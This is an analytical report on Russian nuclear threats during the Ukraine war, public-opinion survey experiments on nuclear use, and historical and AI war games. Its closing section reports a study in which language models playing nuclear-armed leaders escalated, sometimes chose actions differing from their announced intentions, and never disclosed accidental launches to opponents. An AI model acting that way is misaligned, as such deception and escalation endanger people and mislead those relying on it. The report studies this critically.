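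#### Pressure from partners

China and India were buying the oil and gas that Western countries no longer wanted, so Moscow had reason to listen to them. Allison also thinks that neither would benefit if nuclear coercion became more acceptable, because both have nuclear-armed rivals. But the timing limits how much their public statements can explain. Xi spoke about a week after Putin's remarks at Valdai, and the G20 declaration came after the Russian retreat. Only Modi's comment in September and the Indian minister's call came before Valdai, though Beijing may also have warned Moscow in private.

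#### No real intention

Putin has denied that he considered using tactical nuclear weapons when his forces withdrew from Kharkiv and Kherson, but he had every reason to deny it even if it was true. Stronger support for his denial is that he had other options and took them. He called up more troops, began attacking Ukraine's power grid, and finally gave up the city of Kherson. National Security Desk argues that Russian generals do not discuss nuclear use without the president's knowledge, so they were probably preparing options for him. That is plausible, but a president can ask for options without wanting to use them.

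Whichever of these explanations is right, Russia lost the city but saved the army, so the disaster on which the 50 per cent estimate depended never happened. The retreat suggests that Putin preferred a humiliating conventional loss to the risks of a nuclear strike, at least at Kherson. It is weaker evidence of how he would act over Crimea, which he had held since 2014 and valued more.

Fear of the American response and the lack of any good use for a nuclear weapon seem to be the most useful explanations for why Russia did not use one. They reinforced each other, because a strike that promised little gain would have been easy to deter.

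### Karaganov's proposal and the doctrine of 2024

Some Russians thought that their government had been too restrained. In June 2023 Sergei Karaganov, honorary chairman of the Council for Foreign and Defense Policy, published an article in which he argued that the West had lost its fear of nuclear war and that Russia had to restore it. Russia should lower its threshold for nuclear use and move quickly up the ladder of escalation. It could redeploy weapons and warn people to leave places near likely targets. If the West still did not back down over Ukraine, Russia should strike targets in several European countries. (Dmitry Suslov's milder proposal of a harmless explosion came from the same council a year later.)

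Karaganov assumed that the United States would not retaliate, because no sane president would sacrifice Boston for Poznań. NATO's European members had worried about the same thing during the Cold War. He also demanded that the West give up its support for Ukraine and accept a broader strategic retreat, which would be much harder for its governments than halting an offensive or one kind of arms delivery.

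Other Russian specialists objected in print that a strike would be more likely to start a large war than to end one. Putin also turned the idea down when Karaganov pressed him in public in June 2024, saying that the exceptional circumstances in which Russia's doctrine allows nuclear use had not arisen and that he saw no need. Allison does not regard Karaganov as typical of Russian civilian experts, but notes that Dmitri Trenin also wanted a lower threshold for nuclear use. Their articles were not government policy, but they may have helped to frighten Western readers.

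In September 2024 Putin described changes to Russia's policy on nuclear deterrence, and he signed the new text on 19 November. The earlier policy reserved nuclear use in response to a conventional attack mainly for threats to "the very existence of the state". The new one required only a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Russia would also treat an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, a description that plainly fit Ukraine and its allies. The new policy also added reliable warning of a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones across the Russian border as possible grounds for nuclear use.

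Allison thinks the policy's main purpose was to discourage Western governments from building up Ukraine's stock of missiles. Russia, like other nuclear powers, would not want a public document to commit it to using nuclear weapons. Later events support him. After Putin signed the policy, Ukraine continued to hold part of Russia's Kursk region for months and kept firing Western missiles into Russia. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's strategic bombers, although threats to Russia's ability to retaliate had been among Russia's declared grounds for nuclear use since 2020. Russia did not respond to any of this with a nuclear weapon.

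### The Oreshnik missile

On 21 November 2024, two days after the new policy took effect, Russia fired an experimental intermediate-range ballistic missile called Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one carried conventional warheads, which Ukrainian officials said seemed to contain no explosive and did little damage. Putin presented the launch as a reply to Ukraine's first strikes on Russia with longer-range American and British missiles.

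The Dnipro strike came close to a nuclear demonstration strike, but without the nuclear explosion. It showed Europeans a delivery system that could reach their capitals, and produced dramatic television footage of several warheads arriving at great speed. Russia told the United States about the launch beforehand, through the channel the two countries keep for reducing nuclear risks. In doing so, Russia made it much less likely that American officers would mistake the missile for a nuclear attack, and also assured Washington that the strike would not be nuclear.

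The launch achieved little as coercion. Allison observes that it neither approached the nuclear threshold nor extended the area of the fighting. Ukraine went on striking targets in Russia, and in May 2025 its Western allies disclosed that they had lifted all remaining range limits on the weapons they supplied. Nobody had seriously doubted that Russia could deliver a nuclear warhead to Europe, and a conventional strike on a city it had been bombing for nearly three years did not settle whether it would.

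Russia fired the Oreshnik missile again in January 2026, this time at the Lviv region, near the border with Poland, a NATO member. Moscow also announced that it was stationing the missile in Belarus, where Russia had begun to deploy tactical nuclear weapons in 2023.

In August 2025, after an online quarrel with the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev, Donald Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. He did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its limits, which Perkovich counts as an attempt to relieve fear. In June 2026 National Security Desk predicted that a threat to Putin's rule would make nuclear use more likely than in 2022. By November 2026 Russia had not used a nuclear weapon in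 the war.

### What the threats achieved

Russia's nuclear weapons probably helped it most by keeping NATO's own forces out of the war. Bauer believes that the alliance would have entered quickly if Russia had not had them. *Securing Ukraine after the War* (2026) supports this by comparing Russia with Serbia, which had no nuclear weapons and which NATO bombed in 1999, but acknowledges that nobody can establish what NATO would otherwise have done. The arsenal alone may have been enough to keep NATO out. Biden had already ruled out sending American troops before the invasion began, and most of the 135 statements came later.

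There is a good case that the threats delayed Western weapons. Ukraine could not use the longer-range version of the American ATACMS missile against Crimea until early 2024, or fire it into Russia until late that year. Washington held back F-16 fighters until mid-2023, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, refused to send Taurus cruise missiles at all. American officials told reporters that before each decision they asked whether Ukraine needed the weapon and could use it, whether the United States had it, and how Russia would respond. Fear of escalation was therefore one of several reasons for the delays, and it is hard to say how many months it added.

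Analysts disagree about whether the caution was wise. Bauer thinks Ukraine might have won if its partners had supplied different weapons in 2022. Allison defends some of the restraint but considers American policy overcautious from early 2023. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, counts among the successes of the Western response that Ukraine was not conquered and nuclear weapons were not used. Adding weapons gradually let governments watch for a Russian reaction before sending more, but it also gave the Russian army time to adapt.

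Russia's nuclear threats did not stop Ukraine, the country it most needed to influence, from fighting. Ukrainian forces advanced into territory that Putin had just placed under nuclear protection, drove much of the Black Sea Fleet from Crimea, and invaded Russia in August 2024. Ukraine's government had little reason to give in to hints of nuclear use if it expected to lose the country by yielding.

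The retreat from Kherson is a possible exception. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) relays a claim from Woodward's book that Washington made Ukraine let the Russians leave. Ukraine had planned to pursue them with massive strikes, and American intelligence had warned that destroying the retreating force would raise the nuclear risk. If this is right, the threat saved a Russian army by influencing the United States, Ukraine's supplier. But 112.ua reports that the military staff in Wiesbaden who supplied Ukraine with intelligence recommended pressing on in the south, and National Security Desk says Kyiv feared a trap. Washington may have given conflicting advice, and the Ukrainians may have had their own reasons to hold back.

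Repetition weakened the threats, at least those meant to deter arms supplies to Ukraine. Each time Ukraine's partners crossed one of Moscow's "red lines" without a nuclear reply, the next step looked safer. After Ukrainian forces invaded Russia's Kursk region, President Volodymyr Zelensky declared that the whole concept of red lines had crumbled. Perkovich worries that people who have heard many empty warnings may ignore a real one. Western governments tried to avoid that mistake by watching for physical changes in Russia's nuclear forces instead of reacting to each speech.

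Western governments still feared escalation in 2024. When Macron said in February that he could not rule out sending Western troops to Ukraine, Putin warned of a nuclear conflict that could destroy civilization. The United States, Germany, Britain and Poland all said they had no plans to send troops. They had other reasons for staying out, but they still feared fighting Russia directly far more than supplying Ukraine with more missiles.

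## What survey experiments show about public support for nuclear use and retaliation

No government since Japan's in 1945 has had to decide how to respond to another state's nuclear strike. Political scientists have therefore asked ordinary citizens, and more recently officials, how they would respond in hypothetical wars.

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a fictional news story that differ in one feature, such as the number of dead, and randomly assign people to read one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their answers comes from either that feature or luck. Luck matters less when the groups are larger. With 400 people in each of two groups, luck alone will produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points only one time in twenty. With 50 in each group, that threshold rises to nearly 20 points.

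The difference between experimental groups is usually more reliable than the percentage in any one group. If 55 per cent of respondents choose a nuclear strike, that figure depends on the whole scenario, including the details that every group read.

### Striking first

The modern studies began with *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013). It asked a sample of Americans about an attack on an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, and varied how likely a conventional strike was to destroy it. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when both strikes were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The paper concluded that the public had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them mainly by their military usefulness.

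In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino gave three representative groups of Americans a choice like the one Truman is often said to have faced. The groups read mock Associated Press stories about a stalled war with Iran, in which the president could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 Americans or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. More than half of those who read that a nuclear bomb would kill 100,000 civilians preferred to drop it, and almost 60 per cent said they would approve if the president did. Support was only modestly lower among those who read that it would kill 2 million.

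Janina Dill joined Sagan and Valentino in 2022 to compare the American, British, French and Israeli publics. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues report in *Atomic responsiveness* (2025) that the British were the least willing to use nuclear weapons.

None of these scenarios describes a demonstration strike. The targets are a laboratory and a city, and the enemy cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the responses suggest that the public would not automatically reject a nuclear strike if a leader could present it as the way to save soldiers.

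### How the story shapes the answer

The Iran story makes the nuclear option attractive because readers learn that it will probably end the war. The story also leaves out people who would argue against the strike in real life. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs of Staff gave no advice, and quotes one of the researchers as saying that the findings did not apply directly to North Korea, which could retaliate.

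Public support for a nuclear strike also depends on which options people are offered. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that changed parts of the Iran story. One version, shown in a mock article in the study's supplement, cut the expected American deaths to 100. According to Scientific American, more respondents chose a strike that killed 100,000 civilians when they could also choose one that killed 2 million than when the only alternative was no nuclear strike, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Some who had rejected nuclear use altogether switched to the smaller strike.

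That result matters for limited nuclear use because military staffs normally give a leader several options, and a demonstration or a single low-yield strike will look restrained beside a large attack. The survey suggests that this comparison alone could make some people more willing to use nuclear weapons, although a president also has advisers who can point out the effect.

Other changes reduce support. Smetana and colleagues review experiments in which reminders of the laws of war made Americans less willing to bomb a city, and vivid descriptions of the aftermath made them less willing to use nuclear weapons. Signals of nuclear restraint from the adversary had a similar effect. When UMass Amherst researchers asked about the principle instead of a particular war, 83 per cent of Americans said that a nuclear strike on a populated area should never be legal. Some of them would presumably still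 choose such a strike in the Iran scenario, where refusing means American soldiers die.

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that fictional scenarios remove the political stakes that shape opinion in real life. They ran an experiment before the 2016 American election using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. This made the setting more realistic but the results harder to interpret, since people were also responding to Trump.

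### Russians and the warning shot

The survey experiment that comes closest to testing a demonstration strike measured opinion in the country that would carry it out. In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud*, Smetana and Onderco (2023) asked Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO in the Baltic region, in which Russia was losing and Moscow was considering a limited nuclear strike to avert defeat. This is the situation American officials had in mind when they spoke of "escalate to de-escalate".

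The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, interviewed 1,600 adults in 137 towns and villages. According to the Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 71 per cent disagreed with a limited nuclear strike on a NATO base in Poland, even if the Russian army would otherwise lose. Russians opposed nuclear strikes more than the same attacks with conventional weapons. In a conference summary, Smetana and Onderco add that an overwhelming majority would rather risk defeat than accept even a demonstrative nuclear explosion.

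The researchers repeated the work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that opinion had stayed stable despite the war and the accompanying nuclear rhetoric. Russians may be guarded with pollsters in wartime, but a cautious respondent would be more likely to echo official threats than to reject them. A more serious doubt is whether Vladimir Putin would take public opinion into account.

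A government that uses nuclear weapons first must also consider opinion abroad. Schwartz (2024) quotes an early American assessment that a nuclear war against the Soviet Union would meet proportionately more doubt in other countries, particularly in Western Europe, than at home. According to Smetana and colleagues, his own experiments found the American public surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allies and partners. How strongly people condemn a nuclear strike may therefore depend a good deal on who carries it out.

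### After an opponent's limited strike

The most relevant study of the target's side, *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023), surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States on 25 January 2023, during the war in Ukraine. Respondents read a scenario in which Ukraine fired 40 missiles deep into Russia, and Russia then exploded three nuclear weapons of about 15 kilotons each over largely rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 soldiers and civilians. They rated five possible responses separately, so they did not have to choose between a nuclear strike and one alternative.

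Just over 19 per cent of respondents in both Britain and the United States supported a nuclear strike on Russia, and fewer than 5 per cent strongly supported it. 84 per cent of the British and 78 per cent of the Americans wanted an attempt at total global sanctions. Sending Ukraine many more weapons and attacking Russian forces there with conventional weapons were also much more popular than nuclear retaliation. The questionnaire warned, as a president's advisers would, that the more forceful options carried a higher risk of wider nuclear war, which probably reduced support for them.

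Half the respondents, chosen at random, first saw two graphics for a minute about nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that smoke from burning cities might cause. Across both countries, support for nuclear retaliation was 21 per cent among those who had not seen the graphics and just under 18 per cent among those who had. Ingram puts more weight on drops of about a third among American Democrats and British Conservatives, but the numbers are small. Among Conservatives, 38 favoured retaliation without the graphics and 27 with them.

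People are more willing to support nuclear retaliation when their own country is attacked than when an ally is. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, 72 per cent of Americans would support a nuclear response to a nuclear attack on the United States. If Russia attacked a NATO ally such as Poland or Germany, only 37 per cent would support using nuclear weapons against Russia, most of them only if Russia had used them first. The questions differ from Ingram's, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but the gaps are large.

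In *Under the Umbrella*, Allison, Herzog and Ko (2022) found a similar reluctance to retaliate for allies in Asia. They showed 6,623 Americans, Japanese and South Koreans realistic emergency alerts about a North Korean missile attack on an American ally. Few in any of the three countries wanted nuclear retaliation. Support was higher if North Korea had used a nuclear weapon, but Allison and colleagues still describe it as limited. The deaths of American soldiers did not increase American support for nuclear retaliation, which casts doubt on the old idea that troops stationed abroad serve as a "tripwire" whose deaths would force Washington to respond.

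These attacks were all far more violent than a demonstration. No published experiment seems to have tested how people in a target country would want their government to respond to a nuclear explosion that killed nobody. Support for retaliation would probably be lower, but how much lower is unknown. A harmless explosion might also make people less willing to concede if they took it for a bluff, as American intelligence analysts in 1961 expected Soviet leaders to do.

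The studies of retaliation also provide little evidence about public support for concessions, which a demonstration strike is meant to obtain. Someone who opposes a nuclear reply may still want to defy the attacker, and the large majorities for sanctions suggest that most people would. In the earlier worked example, public fury made yielding more damaging for the target government. Ingram's results are consistent with that example, except that the furious public would want mainly non-nuclear responses.

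Sukin and Seitz have designed an experiment that comes closer to the question. They present Americans with hypothetical attacks, conventional or nuclear, on conventional bases, nuclear facilities or civilian facilities in the United States, and ask whether to concede or retaliate. They also record respondents' emotions and reasons. The abstract of their Oxford talk describes the design but gives no findings.

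### Threats tied to an automatic launch

*Out of the Loop* reports three experiments on whether people are more likely to back down in the face of a nuclear threat if a computer will carry it out. Following Schelling, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) reasoned that a leader who hands the launch to a machine gives up some of his freedom to back out, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away his steering wheel.

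The story is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin first warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there, without mentioning nuclear weapons. Every respondent answered questions about this vague threat and then read a more explicit one, in which Russia would immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignored the warning. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other Russia's artificial intelligence will launch automatically if its warning systems detect a NATO missile or aircraft. Western intelligence confirms in both versions that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version that the system is switched on.

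The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the British public. After a vague threat, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56 per cent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Putin's words alone may not explain the increase, because the explicit versions also included an intelligence report.

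Respondents put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did, and the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. When the computer was in control, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent when Putin was. In February 2024 the researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and dropped the sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer statistically clear.

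In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both explicit versions of the Russian threat in random order, one in which Putin would decide whether to launch and one in which a computer would. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent when Putin would decide and 39 per cent when the computer would. Automation therefore made almost no difference to how credible the MPs found the threat, and they did not think it made an accident significantly more likely. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Russia's red line when the launch would be automatic.

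Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, which nobody can bargain with, and so took the safer course. Backing down from an unprecedented machine might also be easier to explain to voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. MPs who had read that an active system would fire automatically still put the chance that it would at only about two in five, so many apparently did not accept the story as written.

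A real government would have even more trouble being believed. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that a state is unlikely to show its enemy an automated system's code, and that if automated threats work, states have a reason to pretend to have such a system. They call the effects of automation, which range from 9 to 13 points, "meaningful but modest", and do not recommend building such a system.

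Explicit threats also had drawbacks for Russia. Compared with the vague warning, they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous, favour higher military spending and become less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automation did not significantly strengthen these reactions. A leader who was losing a war might still make such a threat, because its benefits would come within days, whereas rearmament takes years.

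In these stories, the computer acts for a known state with a known aim. Putin sets the condition that the computer enforces, and NATO can avoid the strike by keeping its missiles and aircraft out of Estonia. The results therefore cannot be extended to an AI acting for itself, whose target might not know what it wanted or whether giving way would help. The stories also end with the threat, before any attack has given the public a reason to want revenge.

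### Officials and public pressure

Political leaders and officials often respond to changes in a hypothetical scenario much as the public does. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which the effect ran in the same direction for both groups more than 98 per cent of the time. But on nuclear questions, other researchers have found larger differences between the two groups, and officials are usually more reluctant to use the weapons. A poll of the public is therefore a poor direct guide to what a cabinet would want, though it may still matter as a source of pressure.

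Smetana and colleagues tested that pressure in late 2024 and early 2025. They asked British parliamentarians, and government employees in policy jobs in both countries, to imagine themselves as national security adviser. In one scenario, Iran had killed 4,700 of their country's troops with missiles and chemical weapons. The researchers varied a fictional poll to show about four in five citizens either supporting or opposing a nuclear response. In another scenario, Pakistan had dropped four tactical nuclear bombs on Indian barracks in Kashmir, and the poll was of Indians.

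| Respondents | Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran, by public view: opposed / in favour | Thought India's leader likely to prefer nuclear retaliation, by Indian view: opposed / in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 420 US government employees | 34% / 57% | 61% / 82% |
| 406 UK government employees | 26% / 42% | 58% / 83% |
| 103 UK parliamentarians | 19% / 35% | 64% / 77% |

Public support raised willingness to advise a first strike by 16 to 23 points, although the result for parliamentarians just missed statistical significance because the sample was so small. The Iran scenario shares a weakness with the earlier studies in that it gave the nuclear option a high chance of destroying the chemical weapons and the conventional option only a moderate one.

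Public opinion mattered less when the enemy had already used nuclear weapons. In a third scenario, North Korea fired two nuclear missiles at an American or British carrier group and the South Korean port of Busan, killing more than 42,000 people. Support for a nuclear reply was higher than in the Iran case, and the poll changed it by only 9 to 11 points. The effect was statistically clear only among the British government employees. Officials may think that after a nuclear attack, military needs, such as destroying the enemy's remaining weapons before it can fire them, outweigh the polls.

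The Kashmir scenario, in which a few nuclear weapons hit a military target, comes closest to the limited strikes that planners have considered. Even when most Indians opposed a nuclear reply, about six in ten respondents expected India's prime minister to favour one. He had publicly threatened a nuclear reply beforehand, which probably raised the figure. Still, the number of officials who expected retaliation should worry a government that planned such a strike in the hope that its opponent would stop.

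Survey respondents also answer in calm conditions. Nobody has died, and they have only a few minutes, no responsibility for the decision and no adviser to argue with them. Pauly and McDermott's account of brinkmanship makes anger and humiliation central to leaders' behavior, but a short news story in a survey can produce only a weak version of either. Real events can shift opinion considerably. *Hawks in the making*, which surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022, found them more willing to use nuclear weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials in simulations have hours to argue and an opponent who responds, which brings them somewhat closer to a real crisis.

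Public opinion is a better guide to how much freedom a leader would have in choosing a response. If an American president answered a limited Russian strike on Ukraine with sanctions and conventional weapons, the public probably would not demand nuclear revenge. But seven in ten Americans support a nuclear reply to a strike on American soil, so the same restraint could be very hard to defend in that case.

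## What war games show, with human players and with language models

In a war game, people play the governments in a crisis. Each side has some forces and makes moves, and umpires decide what happens. A game can reveal options that planners had overlooked and show two teams interpreting the same move differently.

A war game cannot show how likely an outcome is. Most large games run once, and players usually come from one country and have to imagine how the enemy thinks. The designers choose the crisis, and often write the first nuclear strike into it so that there is something to discuss. Players also know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than real leaders.

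### The search for a small enough strike

In January 1974 Richard Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, ordering the Pentagon to prepare limited nuclear options. Under the main American war plan at the time, the president could choose only very large attacks. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, wanted smaller options so that Washington could try to end a war early.

Designing a limited nuclear strike proved difficult. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written two histories of American nuclear planning, recounts how Henry Kissinger asked for an option to use if the Soviet Union invaded Iran. The military first proposed using nearly 200 weapons against targets near the Iranian border, which Kissinger thought absurdly large. It then proposed using a handful of weapons to block two roads, but he worried that Moscow would see so small an attack as a lack of nerve. Perkovich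 (2020), reviewing Kaplan's later book *The Bomb*, describes this dilemma as unresolvable because the strike must be big enough to terrify the enemy, yet small enough for him to recognize it as limited and hold back his own weapons.

Older games suggest that American officials would have been slow to use such an option. In a 2018 article, Reid Pauly examined 26 political-military games that American officials and strategists played between 1958 and 1972. He reported that players were reluctant to cross the nuclear threshold, whether or not the opponent had nuclear weapons, even though the armed forces were writing early nuclear use into their plans for Quemoy and Berlin in the same years. But these games are mainly evidence about first use, and a player unwilling to use nuclear weapons first might still retaliate with them.

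### Proud Prophet, 1983

The best-known game about limited nuclear war was partly Schelling's idea. He proposed it to Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, in November 1981, and directed the umpires when several hundred officers and officials played it in the summer of 1983. According to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, the American side followed NATO's strategy of flexible response and a modified version of the real war plan, while the Soviet side followed Soviet plans as American experts understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly took the main American decisions through stand-ins.

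The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO needed four days to trace. Soviet forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered low-yield nuclear artillery fire. The Soviet side replied in kind, and the front stabilized.

Both sides escalated anyway, first to larger weapons against ports and bridges and then to strategic weapons against military targets. They used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither trusted the other. Finally Weinberger ordered the last stage of NATO's strategy, massive strikes on the Soviet Union, and the simulated war killed half a billion people in all.

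Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear war games* (2024) quotes an account in which the players had become genuinely angry well before that. Deaths in the game had already exceeded those of the Second World War, most of the fighting still counted as "tactical", and neither side would consider surrender. If this account is accurate, the game produced some of the anger that Pauly and McDermott expect in real crises.

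People still disagree about what Proud Prophet showed. Paul Bracken, who chronicled it, says that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards abandoned several ideas, including early nuclear use. Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, says the Americans expected the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire after limited strikes, but it retaliated massively. He concludes that the Americans had misunderstood Soviet doctrine.

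A game with Americans playing both sides cannot establish what Soviet commanders would have done, but Karber's conclusion has some outside support. According to the Stimson Center, American strategists gained access to Soviet war plans after the Cold War and found that the Soviet military had not believed in controlling escalation.

The course of play also fits his account poorly. The Soviet side's first nuclear reply was in kind, and Weinberger ordered the final attack. The game may therefore be better evidence of the danger of following a three-stage strategy to its end than of a Soviet refusal to stop. This is hard to settle, because the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report and much of the story comes from Bracken and Karber. The game's effect on policy is also uncertain, since NATO's 1986 guidelines still provided for limited first use and a second round of strikes.

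Able Archer, NATO's command exercise of November 1983, followed a similar course. The National Security Archive recounts that a limited nuclear attack by the NATO side failed to stop the enemy, and that commanders then requested and carried out much wider strikes. This is much weaker evidence than a game with free play, because NATO held the exercise to practise releasing nuclear weapons, and the officers would have had little to practise if the limited attack had worked.

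### Two answers to one Russian strike

Barack Obama's National Security Council played the same scenario twice, as Kaplan describes in *The Bomb* (2020). As The Cipher Brief's *The Latest US Nuclear War Game Gets Real* summarizes it, Russia invades a Baltic country, NATO forces begin to win, and Russia fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at them.

The first group consisted of deputies, the officials one level below the cabinet. Defense One's *Esper Plays Nuclear War* (2020) reports that they answered with a conventional strike. In Kaplan's account Colin Kahl, then Vice-President Joe Biden's national security adviser, argued that the first nuclear attack since 1945 would turn the world against Russia, and that an American nuclear reply would throw that advantage away. (Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy in the autumn of 2022, when Washington reportedly threatened Russia with a conventional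 response.)

A month later the cabinet secretaries and military leaders chose to respond with nuclear weapons. They thought they had to in order to keep their credibility with allies and adversaries, according to an account quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. They fired a few at Belarus, which had played no part in the attack. Presumably they wanted to hit an ally of Russia rather than Russia itself, much as NATO's planners had once preferred targets in Eastern Europe.

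The two groups served the same president and defended much the same interests. A Russian planner could not have predicted the American response from those interests alone, because it depended on which officials took part and which argument they accepted. Neither group gave Russia what it wanted, but the second game stopped after the strike on Belarus, so nobody had to decide what Moscow would do next.

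In February 2020 Mark Esper, the American defence secretary, took part in an exercise at Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces. In the scenario, Russia used a low-yield nuclear weapon in Europe and the United States replied with a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon had just sent its new low-yield Trident warhead to sea, and it told reporters about the exercise soon afterwards, so publicity may have been one purpose of the exercise.

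Institutes outside government have run similar games, and two of them included a demonstration strike. In 2022 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, ran a game about a war over Taiwan in which the team playing China detonated a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a demonstration. The game ended before the American team could reply. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a game that combined two wars. Russia moved into a Baltic state and then used nuclear weapons on a limited scale to avoid defeat, while North Korea secretly used biological weapons and separately set off a nuclear explosion to threaten South Korea and its partners. Unlike the single-crisis games, this one examined whether an enemy in a second region would take advantage of the first war.

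### A contest between language models

War games with human players are expensive and rarely repeated. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, can play many games cheaply. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. One country had more warheads and the other a far larger army, as in the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

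On every turn a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It chose from a ladder of 30 options adapted from Kahn's. The models saw only the descriptions, and the program used hidden numbers to keep score. These are some of the rungs:

| Score | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight kinds of concession | From complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
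| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear signalling | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 250 | Nuclear demonstration | Atmospheric test or remote explosion |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | Tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes, with a threat of strategic ones |
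| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attack the capital and population centres |

Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. The program also created accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only that model received notice of the accident, and its opponent saw just the resulting action. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents responded to the accidents as if they were deliberate.

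Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions for which he could observe a response. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25 per cent of these actions, and after 18 per cent of those at or above limited nuclear use. Models sometimes de-escalated by fighting less hard, but no model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly.

### What the rules rewarded

These results depend heavily on how Payne scored the game. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won outright, so a model that answered a nuclear strike with restraint lost ground. Even a demonstration gained territory against an opponent who used only conventional weapons, although a real explosion over the sea would not move the front line. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had gone at least as far as limited nuclear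 use, which was another reason to go that far.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Another included a warning that backing down would make allies defect. GPT-5.2 went as far as tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In the mineral-rights scenario, for example, the side holding more territory on the fifteenth and last turn took everything, so a model that was behind on that turn had nothing to lose within the game by using a nuclear weapon.

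The figures are also less precise than they look. Most of the 268 actions were announcements, deployments, demonstrations or threats. An appendix lists only 28 turns at or above limited use, followed by 4 retreats, or 14 per cent. One more retreat would raise the figure to 18. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to about 31 per cent, so the difference between 18 and 25 may be due to chance. In the remaining cases, some opponents stayed at the same level of escalation and others escalated. Payne also gives no separate rate for demonstrations, and no rate of retreat after purely conventional moves for comparison.

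Another problem is that the ladder scores a threat to destroy cities higher (850) than several actual tactical strikes (725), so a model that went from making the threat to carrying out the strikes would count as having de-escalated.

Press coverage exaggerated the study. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, quotes a New York Post headline about "bloodthirsty" models that were more ready for nuclear war than humans, and writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95 per cent of the time. In Payne's study, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, but such actions made up a small share of the roughly 650 choices. Payne also had no human players to compare the models with. Singer argues that no political leader would hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine or follow its advice blindly,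 and that research on such cases distracts from more likely dangers, such as AI-enabled weapons that leave leaders less time to think.

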